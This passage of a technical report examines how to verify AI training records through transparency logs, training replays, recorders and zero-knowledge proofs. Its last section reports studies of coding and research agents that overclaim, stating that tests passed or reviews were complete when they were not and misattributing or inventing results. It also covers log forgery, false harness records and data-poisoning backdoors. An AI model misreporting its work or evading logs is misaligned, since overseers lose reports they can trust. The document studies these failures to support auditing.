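Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single trusted witness is enough to show that a log only grows. Split views require several, because the operator could show each witness a different history. Readers therefore accept a root only if it has signatures from a minimum number of witnesses in a known group. If the group has n witnesses and readers require q signatures, two conflicting roots can both pass only if some witnesses signed both:

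```
witnesses that signed both ≥ 2q − n
```

An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions of the log. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of eight signatures, the operator has to corrupt only one witness to get both versions accepted. If readers require 12 signatures, the operator has to corrupt nine, but the log will stall whenever more than three witnesses are offline.

Haber and Stornetta proposed an early form of this idea, in which a document's digest determined which clients had to sign, so that nobody could pick signers who would collude with them. If 10% of clients were dishonest and 20 had to sign, a forger would expect to try about 10²⁰ digests before finding one that selected only dishonest clients.

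Witness networks are still young. Transparency.dev describes 15 dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by trusted custodians. One Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so they offer less independence than 15 separate organisations would. Transparency.dev also reports that in 2026 TrustFabric was running test witnesses and still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports that another operator had load-tested a witness with 50,000 logs but not yet launched its production version. Witnesses also don't examine a log's contents, so they would countersign invented scores as long as nobody changed them later.

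### Rekor and SCITT in 2026

Sigstore records each model signing in Rekor, its public transparency log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the signature file includes the log entry's identifier, timestamp and inclusion proof, which a user can check along with the signature. The model's training records enter the log only if the company signs and submits them too.

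Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version of the Rekor log in October 2025. The new version serves the log as static files, which cost less to run, and no longer stores attestations. A company that relies on it must keep its own copies, because a lost file can't be recovered from its digest in the log. Sigstore's *Releases* lists support for witnesses from November 2025.

The public service still uses the older version by default. Sigstore abandoned its plan to switch because the new version requires changes to the programs that use it, and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more. Projects can opt in to the new version, and NVIDIA has done so for software called AICR. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the team wanted to search the log for entries under its own identity that no release had produced, since these would suggest that someone had stolen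 its credentials. On the old version, the search ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. The new version supplies entries in blocks of 256, making the search roughly 100 times faster, so a single worker can keep up.

A valid log entry is evidence only about the artifact it names. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. An attacker could attach a genuine Rekor entry for a different artifact, and verification would still succeed. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

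The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has generalised these logs to statements of any kind. Its architecture, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), became a proposed standard in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe the procedure:

1. An issuer signs a statement, such as SLSA provenance for candidate 27.
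2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline.

The standard's sample receipt comes from a log with eight entries, so it contains three digests, as in the tree above. The service has to log its registration policy, so an auditor can see which rules applied when the service accepted a statement. An issuer can collect receipts from several services, which makes it less dependent on any one operator.

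An auditor should still read the log with some care, because statements may appear out of the order in which issuers signed them. If attackers steal a service's key, the service may roll its log back to an earlier point and issue new receipts, so a log can contain a break even when its operator is honest. The companion standard, which defines common commands for using these services, was still with the editors in August 2026, according to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

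### What a pipeline should log, and when

An entry is most useful if the pipeline makes it before anyone knows the result. Suppose the company logs the digest of dataset B only after training, and candidate 27 is then found to repeat private information. The company could delete the 12 private rows, log the digest of the cleaned file and claim that the model was never trained on those rows. If the original digest was logged before training started, the cleaned file won't match it. The early entry stops the company from picking a convenient file afterwards, though it doesn't prove that the run read the original file.

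| When | What to log | What the entry could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Plan, number of runs and selection rule; digests of P, A, B and the test set | New rules or data chosen after the results |
| Before each run | Run number; digests of code and settings; the log's latest root | A run missing from the final report |
| During each run | Digest of each checkpoint | Weights brought in from another run |
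| After each run | Outcome; digest of the weights | Later changes to the weights |
| After each test | Digests of the candidate, test set and score file | Repeated tests with only the best one reported |
| At selection | Winner, reason and any human override | A reason invented later |
| At release | Digest of every published file | A release that differs from the selected model |

With two checkpoints per run, the 40-run search produces about 200 entries. The training service should not start a job until it has an inclusion proof for the entry announcing that job. Certificate Transparency lets a log return a signed promise to add an entry, but Valsorda notes that clients of newer logs check the inclusion proof itself. Rekor's new version takes a few seconds to return a proof, which is a negligible delay for a run of over two hours.

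### Finding runs that never reached the log

The log can prove that nobody changed an entry after it was made, but not that the entry was true or that the pipeline submitted every entry it should have. Birkholz and colleagues state that issuers can register false statements and can withhold some of their statements. In one test of AI agents' activity records, falsified records still had valid hash chains.

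Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because browsers can reject a certificate that isn't in a log. A customer could likewise refuse to install a model that has no receipt. This gives the company a reason to log candidate 27 but not the other 39, since no customer will try to install those.

Gaps in the run numbers are better evidence of missing runs if the job scheduler, rather than the agent, assigns the numbers. The scheduler gives each job the next number, logs it and only then releases the processors. Missing runs at the end leave no gap, so either the plan has to state the total number of runs in advance or the scheduler has to log it when the search closes. A run that has a start entry but no end entry also needs an explanation.

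The auditor can then compare the log with the bill for computing. If every run used eight GPUs for as long as run 27, which took 2 hours and 39 minutes, the search should have used 848 GPU-hours:

```
40 runs × 8 GPUs × 2.65 hours =   848 GPU-hours
billed                        = 1,060 GPU-hours
unexplained                   =   212 GPU-hours, or 10 runs
```

A difference between the bill and the log may have an innocent cause, such as debugging or another team's work on the same account. The comparison is most reliable when an outside cloud provider issues the bill and the pipeline has its own account. It works poorly for small jobs. Testing a candidate on the holdout might take a few minutes, so the company could do it repeatedly without noticeably changing the bill. The holdout therefore needs its own safeguard, such as a separate service that keeps the questions and logs each use. An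 audit should also look for log entries with no matching job, since these may come from someone who has stolen a key.

### Secrets and deleted data

A company can keep its records private by logging only their digests, as Haber and Stornetta proposed for documents. Digests alone don't protect short or predictable records, which are as easy to guess as FG-Trac's hashed identifiers. An accuracy percentage with one decimal place, for instance, has only 1,001 possible values. The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the pipeline adds to each record before hashing and stores with the record. An outsider who doesn't have the salt can't test guesses against the digest.

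Even if the entries in a public log are unreadable, a competitor could count them to estimate how many models the company trains and when. Mih (2026), an individual's draft and not an IETF standard, proposes that operators keep the log themselves and send only signed roots to outside witnesses. An auditor who later receives the entries can check them against those roots. However, outsiders have no copy of the entries, so if the company destroys them, the witnesses can show that a log of a certain size existed but not what it contained.

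Deleting personal data is harder. Suppose the company must delete the 12 private rows from dataset B. If it logged only one digest of the whole file, nobody can check the remaining rows against that digest. The company can avoid this by building a separate Merkle tree over the rows, with a salt for each row, and logging the root before training. It can then delete the 12 rows and their salts but keep their digests. The remaining rows and those 12 digests still produce the logged root, so an auditor can confirm that nothing else changed. Without the salts, nobody can use the leftover digests to test guesses about the deleted rows, but whether keeping them satisfies a privacy regulator is a legal question.

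Crosby and Wallach also designed a way to delete log entries. Each entry carries a mark that shows whether the operator must keep it, and the digests higher in the tree cover the marks below them. The operator can remove a branch and prove that it contained nothing marked for keeping. In one simulation, they deleted 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. A pipeline could mark every candidate's scores as permanent and let debugging output expire, as long as the agent doesn't choose the marks. Auditors would have to finish some checks before the deletion, because the operator can't produce every proof afterwards.

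### Blockchains compared with ordinary logs

A blockchain is a hash chain whose links are blocks of entries. Many computers hold copies and follow shared rules to agree on the next block. A company could show two readers different histories on a large public blockchain only by controlling much of the network or cutting one reader off from it. This is stronger protection than a few witnesses offer, especially if the same team runs them all.

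Public blockchains are a poor place for full lineage records because they usually charge for each entry, let anyone read it and make deletion practically impossible. Publishing only the log's root avoids most of these problems, since the root is a single digest however many entries the log holds. FG-Trac does this with its training logs. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* applies a similar idea to Rekor.

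For most companies, an ordinary log with independent witnesses is probably the better choice because it is cheaper and faster. A public blockchain is more useful when the parties to a dispute can't agree on whom to trust as a witness. A private blockchain adds little if a single company runs all its computers, because that company can rebuild it just as it could rebuild the 40-record chain above.

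There is little evidence from working pipelines to settle the choice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of oversight tools for machine learning, including audit logs and provenance records. Many of the studies proposed an architecture or built a prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic production conditions.

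## Checking that the recorded training took place

A record can carry a valid signature and remain unaltered in a public log, yet describe training that never happened. Suppose the company trained candidate 27 on A, B and a third dataset, C, that it had no right to use, then recorded a run on A and B alone, with an invented loss curve and the digest of the real weights. To expose the false record, an auditor has to test whether training with the recorded inputs produces the recorded weights.

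### Replaying part of a run

The most direct test is a replay. The auditor loads the checkpoint that run 27 saved at step 500, runs the recorded program on the recorded examples in the same order up to step 1,000, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved there. If the company had secretly mixed in C, the two sets of weights should differ. The replay would take about 80 minutes on eight GPUs. For a model that took months to train, an auditor could replay only a few randomly chosen segments. The company would have to log the digests of all its checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor had picked.

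Unfortunately, an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, for example:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4   →   100 + 0.4   →   100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)   →   100 + 0.8   →   101
```

A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the number of GPUs and sometimes which part finishes first. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list further causes of differing results. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero. Each maker's random number generator also turns the same seed into a different sequence.

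These differences grow during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared two runs of a model with 150 million weights, using the same seed, code and settings. By step 7,500, the two runs were 1.12 apart on the paper's measure of distance, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds.

An auditor can limit the drift by replaying short segments and accepting small differences, but a cheat can exploit this allowance because any weights within the tolerance pass, including weights that no honest run produced. The tolerance is also hard to set. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 4-bit arithmetic on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using ordinary software and identical data. The training losses typically differed by 0.75%, but the gap reached 13% at one step. A tolerance wide enough for every honest run here would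 leave a lot of room for tampering, while a strict one would lead auditors to accuse honest companies. Small changes matter because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Making replays match exactly

The auditor would need no tolerance if honest replays always matched to the last bit. Many training frameworks have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports building it into the training of a large model with minimal loss of speed, mainly to help debugging. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight GPUs. However, an auditor with different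 chips would still get different weights.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an early solution for cases where the trainer and auditor use different chips. The trainer computes with extra digits, rounds the intermediate results and shares some of its rounding decisions with the auditor. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical models, the largest with 117 million weights.

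Donaghy and colleagues went further with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software fixes the order of every sum and uses the same rounding rules on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It also defines the training data as a single sequence that doesn't depend on the number of machines. An auditor with one computer can therefore repeat a training step from a 48-GPU cluster, one GPU's share at a time, and compare the digests. The team released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

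Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. Computing a digest of the full training state added about six seconds to each step, or 21% of the time on the full cluster. At the speeds the team measured, replaying the run on a single high-end GPU would take about 15 minutes per step and almost two and a half years in total. The team therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. Volunteers also have to trust the replay software, which depends on a proprietary library from Gensyn, the team's company.

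Rhyner and colleagues reduced the overhead by making the sums exact, so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In the 4-bit format they use, each number is a small whole number times a power of two. If a sum of products is small enough to fit in the GPU's 24 available bits, no rounding occurs. This was true of 99.2% of the matrix results in their data. CertiSum checks for this during training and recalculates the uncertain results with slower, exact methods.

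With CertiSum, a model with eight billion weights was identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps. On AMD chips, it also stayed identical when the number of GPUs changed partway through. CertiSum added 12% to 61% to the time per step with larger inputs and up to 77% with smaller ones, but was often still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. It seems to add much less overhead than Open-1B's method, though 200 steps is a tiny fraction of a full training run.

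### Two earlier methods

Jia and colleagues proposed sampled replay in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves frequent checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. The verifier replays the segments in which the weights changed most and accepts each result that is close enough to the saved checkpoint. Jia and colleagues assumed that faking a passing series of checkpoints would take at least as much computation as honest training. Researchers later produced passing fakes with much less computation, partly by exploiting the allowed difference between replayed and saved checkpoints. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats proof-of-learning as a method that attackers can subvert.

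Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, which replaces much of the work of re-running the training with a test of what the model has memorized. A language model does slightly better on text it has just been trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. The verifier receives the data, its order and the checkpoints, then tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples listed just before it. If the developer listed a dataset but left it out of training, the expected improvement would be missing.

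This test is much worse at detecting training that was left out of the record. If the record lists only A and B, a model also trained on C can still show all the expected signs of A and B, and the verifier has no reason to test for C. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, confirmed this weakness in experiments and developed a system that detects such additions.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system replays randomly chosen steps on the trainer's own machine while training is under way. A separate program, called the recorder here, watches each step and writes a signed log:

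1. Before the step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a digest of the examples, and a digest of the optimizer state (running figures, such as averages of past gradients, that help set the size of each update).
2. The trainer updates the model, and the recorder adds the new fingerprint and the new optimizer digest.
3. A random number computed from these entries and a secret key decides whether to check the step. The experiments checked 1% of steps.
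4. If the step is chosen, the recorder restores the earlier state, runs the declared update program on the same examples and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one and discards the signing key.

The trainer has to commit to a result before finding out whether the recorder will check it. The replay uses the same chips and compiled program as the original training, so an honestly reported result can match the replay's exactly.

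Storing or hashing all the weights after every step would be slow, so the fingerprint uses a smaller calculation. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns:

```
fingerprint        r = θQ
hidden change      δQ = 0,  where δ ≠ 0
```

Here θ is the weight matrix, Q is the random matrix and δ is a change to one row of θ. Each column of the fingerprint r is the weight matrix's response to one fixed test input, so r describes behaviour. If Q has 40 columns, a change to 40 or fewer weights in a row always alters r, and a change that leaves r the same must affect at least 41 weights in that row and balance them precisely. The recorder stores only a digest of r. Anyone with the released weights can later repeat the calculation and look for the same digest in the log.

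Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes and that a dishonest one is less likely to pass as the number of false steps increases. A step on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, and the recorder compares that state in full. Each such step therefore has about a 1% chance of exposure:

| False steps | Chance that the recorder checks at least one |
|---|---|
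| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

In the experiments, the system caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But the experimenters spread the tampering evenly across training, which gave the system many chances to detect it. The system would be much more likely to miss the same amount of tampering if it were concentrated in a few steps.

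The proof gives far less protection against someone who alters only the weights and balances the changes to preserve the fingerprint. If 41 weights out of a billion change, the proof guarantees only about a four in ten billion chance of detection per step. The evidence that the check catches this kind of cheating therefore has to come from experiments. Liu and Sharma tried to retrain a model with 100 million weights so that its answers to chosen texts changed but its fingerprint didn't. In their published results, the check caught all the altered models. This is encouraging, but a different attack might evade the check.

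The most important assumption is that the trainer can't tamper with the recorder. The proofs assume cryptographic evidence that the recorder ran correctly. To save time, the working version instead relies on an obfuscated program (one designed to be hard to understand or modify) running on a machine the trainer otherwise controls. In one test, an AI agent spent eight hours trying to forge a log and failed. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this wasn't a professional security audit, and a company with a strong motive could spend far longer.

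The verifier must also issue a new number for each run and count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer could keep restarting until the random checks missed every false step. For the 40-run search, these numbers would give an auditor a count of the attempts from outside the company, if the company registered every run.

The log keeps the training method and the text of the data secret, but the verifier needs the model's starting weights and released weights. The recorder also hashes every passage of a fixed length. With these hashes, dataset B's supplier could test whether the 12 private rows entered training, if each row is at least that long. The test would miss a reworded copy, and anyone who can guess a passage can check whether it was used. The system measures and limits the size of the update program to stop a trainer from hiding data inside it.

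The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with two billion weights trained on two GPUs. This overhead is low enough for many research teams. Nobody has yet shown how the system performs on models hundreds of times larger.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To prove how it trained a model, the company publishes commitments (similar to digests) to its data and weights. It then proves that running the declared program on the committed data gives the committed weights. The verifier doesn't have to see the data, repeat the training or trust a recorder on the company's machine.

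A matrix product shows how checking can be much cheaper than computing. To test a claim that AB = C, the verifier can choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare two results:

```
A(Br)   and   Cr
```

A verifier can check a claimed matrix product AB = C by choosing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual way of computing AB takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. Zero-knowledge systems use related checks on committed numbers, so the verifier never sees A, B or C. Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it.

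*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning. The system proves each training step and combines the proofs into one final proof. This also covers which examples the program drew, which the trainer can keep hidden, and whether the program stayed within limits on each data source. Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. The final proof was 4 to 6 MB and took less than a fifth of a second to check.

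Suppose run 27 had trained a LoRA adapter on its 14.9 million tokens. If each step covers 2,048 tokens, proving the run would take roughly 34 to 63 hours, compared with less than three hours for the original run. That might be acceptable for one released model but would be slow for all 40 candidates.

The proof also restricts how the company trains. These proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so Akgül and colleagues had to use fixed-point arithmetic and approximate some functions. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proof usually also reveals the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which program the proof covers.

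Proofs take longer for larger models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that another system, VeriLoRA, needs about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA step for a model with 13 billion weights. Proofs of full training, in which every weight can change, have covered only much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) introduced an early system for proving full training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

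Existing methods of proving training are still far from practical for frontier models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that they would multiply the computing needed for a frontier training run by about 500,000, so proving one day of training would take as much computing as almost 1,400 years of training.

One paper proposes proving only randomly selected training steps. During training, the company would commit to intermediate results, while devices on the network cables independently recorded the traffic between machines. The proof would cover the GPU's actual rounding, so training would not need to use fixed-point arithmetic. The paper estimates that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a prototype would take around three years. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design also excludes reinforcement learning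 and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, although both are important in current frontier models.

Some systems have the more modest goal of proving a property, such as a finished model's score. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates such proofs from proofs of training steps. In Liang and colleagues' system, which proves a score, the company commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test, and the company proves the result without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use this to check candidate 27's accuracy on new questions, but a model secretly trained on C could pass as easily as one trained honestly.

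### Attested output lineage

The test results in a lineage record are also valid only if the named model produced the answers. A trusted execution environment, such as the one Atlas uses, can report which software started, but existing reports don't show what happened afterwards. If one machine holds several models, a bug or an attacker could send the test questions to a different model or overwrite the answers.

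Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, EVOLVE, adds checks to the program before it runs. Whenever the program writes to memory or makes certain jumps to other code, a small monitor checks that the write or jump comes from the requested model. It skips writes to temporary storage that can't affect the protected areas. Any violation changes a flag from 1 to 0. At the end, the hardware signs a report containing the flag and digests of the input and output. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker and the firmware, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks.

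On average, a request took 1.07 times as long for decision trees, which are simple classifiers, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. EVOLVE covers requests to finished models and doesn't verify training runs. It could strengthen the link between candidate 27 and its score file, but the prototype runs on Intel processors, while large language models run mostly on GPUs.

### Comparing the methods

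Methods that require less trust in the trainer are generally slower or require more disclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning random samples of the computation in an isolated facility as the first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they improve enough.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the trainer must disclose | Cost | Largest model shown |
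|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a fixed order (Open-1B) | Replay software | Data, code and checkpoints | Training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower, plus the replay | 1.6 billion weights, full training |
| Replay with exact sums (CertiSum) | Replay software | Data, code and checkpoints | 12% to 77% more time per step, plus the replay | 8 billion weights, 200 steps |
| Training Witnesses | Recorder on the trainer's machine | Starting and released weights; hashes of the data | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion weights |
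| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | Proof system and its software | Training procedure; commitments to data and weights | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion weights, single LoRA steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (zkLLMPoT) | Proof system and its software | Model architecture; commitment to the weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion weights |
| Attested output lineage (EVOLVE) | Chip, firmware and monitor | Inputs, outputs and software measurements | 1.07 to 2.13 times the usual time per request | Small classifiers |

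Replay is probably the best choice for the company in the example, because its runs are short and an auditor could work on its premises without taking copies of the data. Replaying four of the 40 runs in full would take about 85 GPU-hours, a tenth of the original search. If only one run were false, a random sample of four would include it 10% of the time. The auditor should therefore always replay candidate 27 and use the random sample for the rejected candidates.

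## Records written by the agents they describe

Most of the checks described so far compare files, digests or weights with a written record, so they work only if that record was accurate when written. When an AI agent runs the experiments, it writes the account of its own work, and its harness (the program that carries out its tool calls) writes the log. A false entry can then receive a valid signature and enter an append-only log before anyone compares it with what happened.

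Three documents can describe the same work. In the example, the agent's report is the message it writes at the end of the search, perhaps "Trained and tested all 40 candidates; candidate 27 is best at 82.7%". The harness's log lists the commands the agent issued and the output it received. An outside account is a record that neither the agent nor the harness can edit, such as the job scheduler's list of jobs. An auditor can find false claims in the report by comparing it with the log, and errors in the log by comparing it with an outside account.

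### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with such agents. A language model split each agent's final message into claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one logged action, such as a file edit or a command, using fixed rules and, where those failed, a model. On average, the reports covered 9.4% of the logged actions.

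Much of this gap comes from the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a session with both numbers could score at most 7% even if every claim were accurate. The actual median was about 5%, which shows how little an auditor could reconstruct without the log. When a model tried to list the kinds of action in a session from the report alone, it scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is perfect. The 5% figure does not measure dishonesty, because readers would not want a report to list every file an agent opened.

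Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote that all tests passed, but its log showed searches through the test files and no command that ran them. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but no logged command did so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because the model that judged them agreed with a human reader only 56% of the time and usually erred in the agent's favor.

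Reports also tended to drift towards the agent's original plan. In 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the researchers reduced each document to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. When an agent had followed its plan, its report resembled the log at least as closely as the plan. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. This measure is coarse and doesn't prove that particular statements were false, but it gives auditors of an automated search a reason to check that a report describes the experiments the agent actually ran.

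### Claims about unfinished work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand against the earlier conversation and tool records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also examined 339 such claims that an agent had admitted were wrong after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 8% attached real evidence to the wrong thing. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older version of the code, and the new version had not yet started. A model pipeline would make the same mistake if it reported an earlier checkpoint's safety test as a test of the released weights. Including the digest of the tested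 weights in the score file would expose the mismatch.

These sessions were ordinary work, so the researchers couldn't control what the agents had to do. In a controlled test, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each model to say how it had scoped its review. Every set of files was small enough for the models to read in full. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

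The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool's output. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs.

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

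The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In a further 1,200 runs, requiring agents to delegate work to subagents increased the number of complete reviews. But for each of the six models tested in those runs, at least 83% of the remaining incomplete reviews contained no proper warning of the gap.

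The rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and another language model classified the agents' statements. The finding about unread files is more reliable because it comes directly from the tool records. If an agent in the example claimed to have checked all of dataset B for private information, an auditor could test the claim the same way, by looking for parts of B that never appeared in the agent's tool output.

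### Research papers and the files behind them

An agent that trains models has to report experiments as well as file reviews. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 unsolved research problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good result had to meet. Each agent could work without a time limit and had to submit a paper with its code and logs.

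None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The problems overlapped:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate files and records | 128 |
| Paper and code did not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence | 85 |
| Paper claimed work that the agent had not done | 68 |

The problem in the first row counted against completeness instead of integrity. The missing records included plans and the training logs for individual random seeds, which an auditor would need most.

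GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 later checked 30 submissions, it also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but it passed 12 submissions where GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The ranking therefore looks more reliable than the exact failure rate.

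An agent's own checks can mislead it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the same script. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the finished runs with the original plan would have revealed the missing ones, which is a good reason to commit the plan before the search and keep it separate from the launch script.

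### Invented and misattributed numbers

A number that contradicts the evidence may be invented, or it may be a real result from some other run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues separated the two by going back to the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submitted papers by hand. After they removed settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained:

| Where the number came from | Results |
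|---|---|
| The experiment that the paper described | 158 |
| A different run, metric or experiment | 47 |
| Not found in the agent's files | 6 |

After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Some papers reported one seed's result as an average over several seeds, or gave the proposed method a score that belonged to the baseline. The six missing numbers may not have been invented either, because an agent can compute a value and never save it.

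Automatically searching an agent's files for the reported number is nearly useless as a check, because it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, and that value occurred 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a training setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files. It then repeats the search with slightly different numbers to see whether the match could be a coincidence. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correct. However, it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also correct, so a result it can't verify needs a human reviewer and shouldn't count as false.

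The checker has to guess links that a lineage record could supply. If the release note's figure of 82.7% pointed to a score file, and that file listed candidate 27's digest and the test set, an auditor would not need to infer the connection from nearby words. The agent could still point to the wrong file, but a program could catch that error by comparing identifiers.

All of these checks need the agent's files or logs, which outsiders often can't get. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of 24 AI research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

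### When the log is wrong

Comparing a report with a log is useful only if the log is accurate. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present could check a harness's log. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log but wrote it themselves, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model reviewed the code and had to cite the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard.

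To test how well a hash chain protects a harness's log, the team added one to a harness called aider and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In the other half, it added a sentence the model had never written, saying that every test passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider wrote.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but the saved log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 made through SWE-agent, 37 were missing from the logs, and the gaps affected 19 of 28 runs. The harness had rejected 21 of the missing calls for arriving together and 14 for an argument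 it doesn't accept. The cause of the other two is unknown. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or labels in only 33 of 365 unaltered records, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

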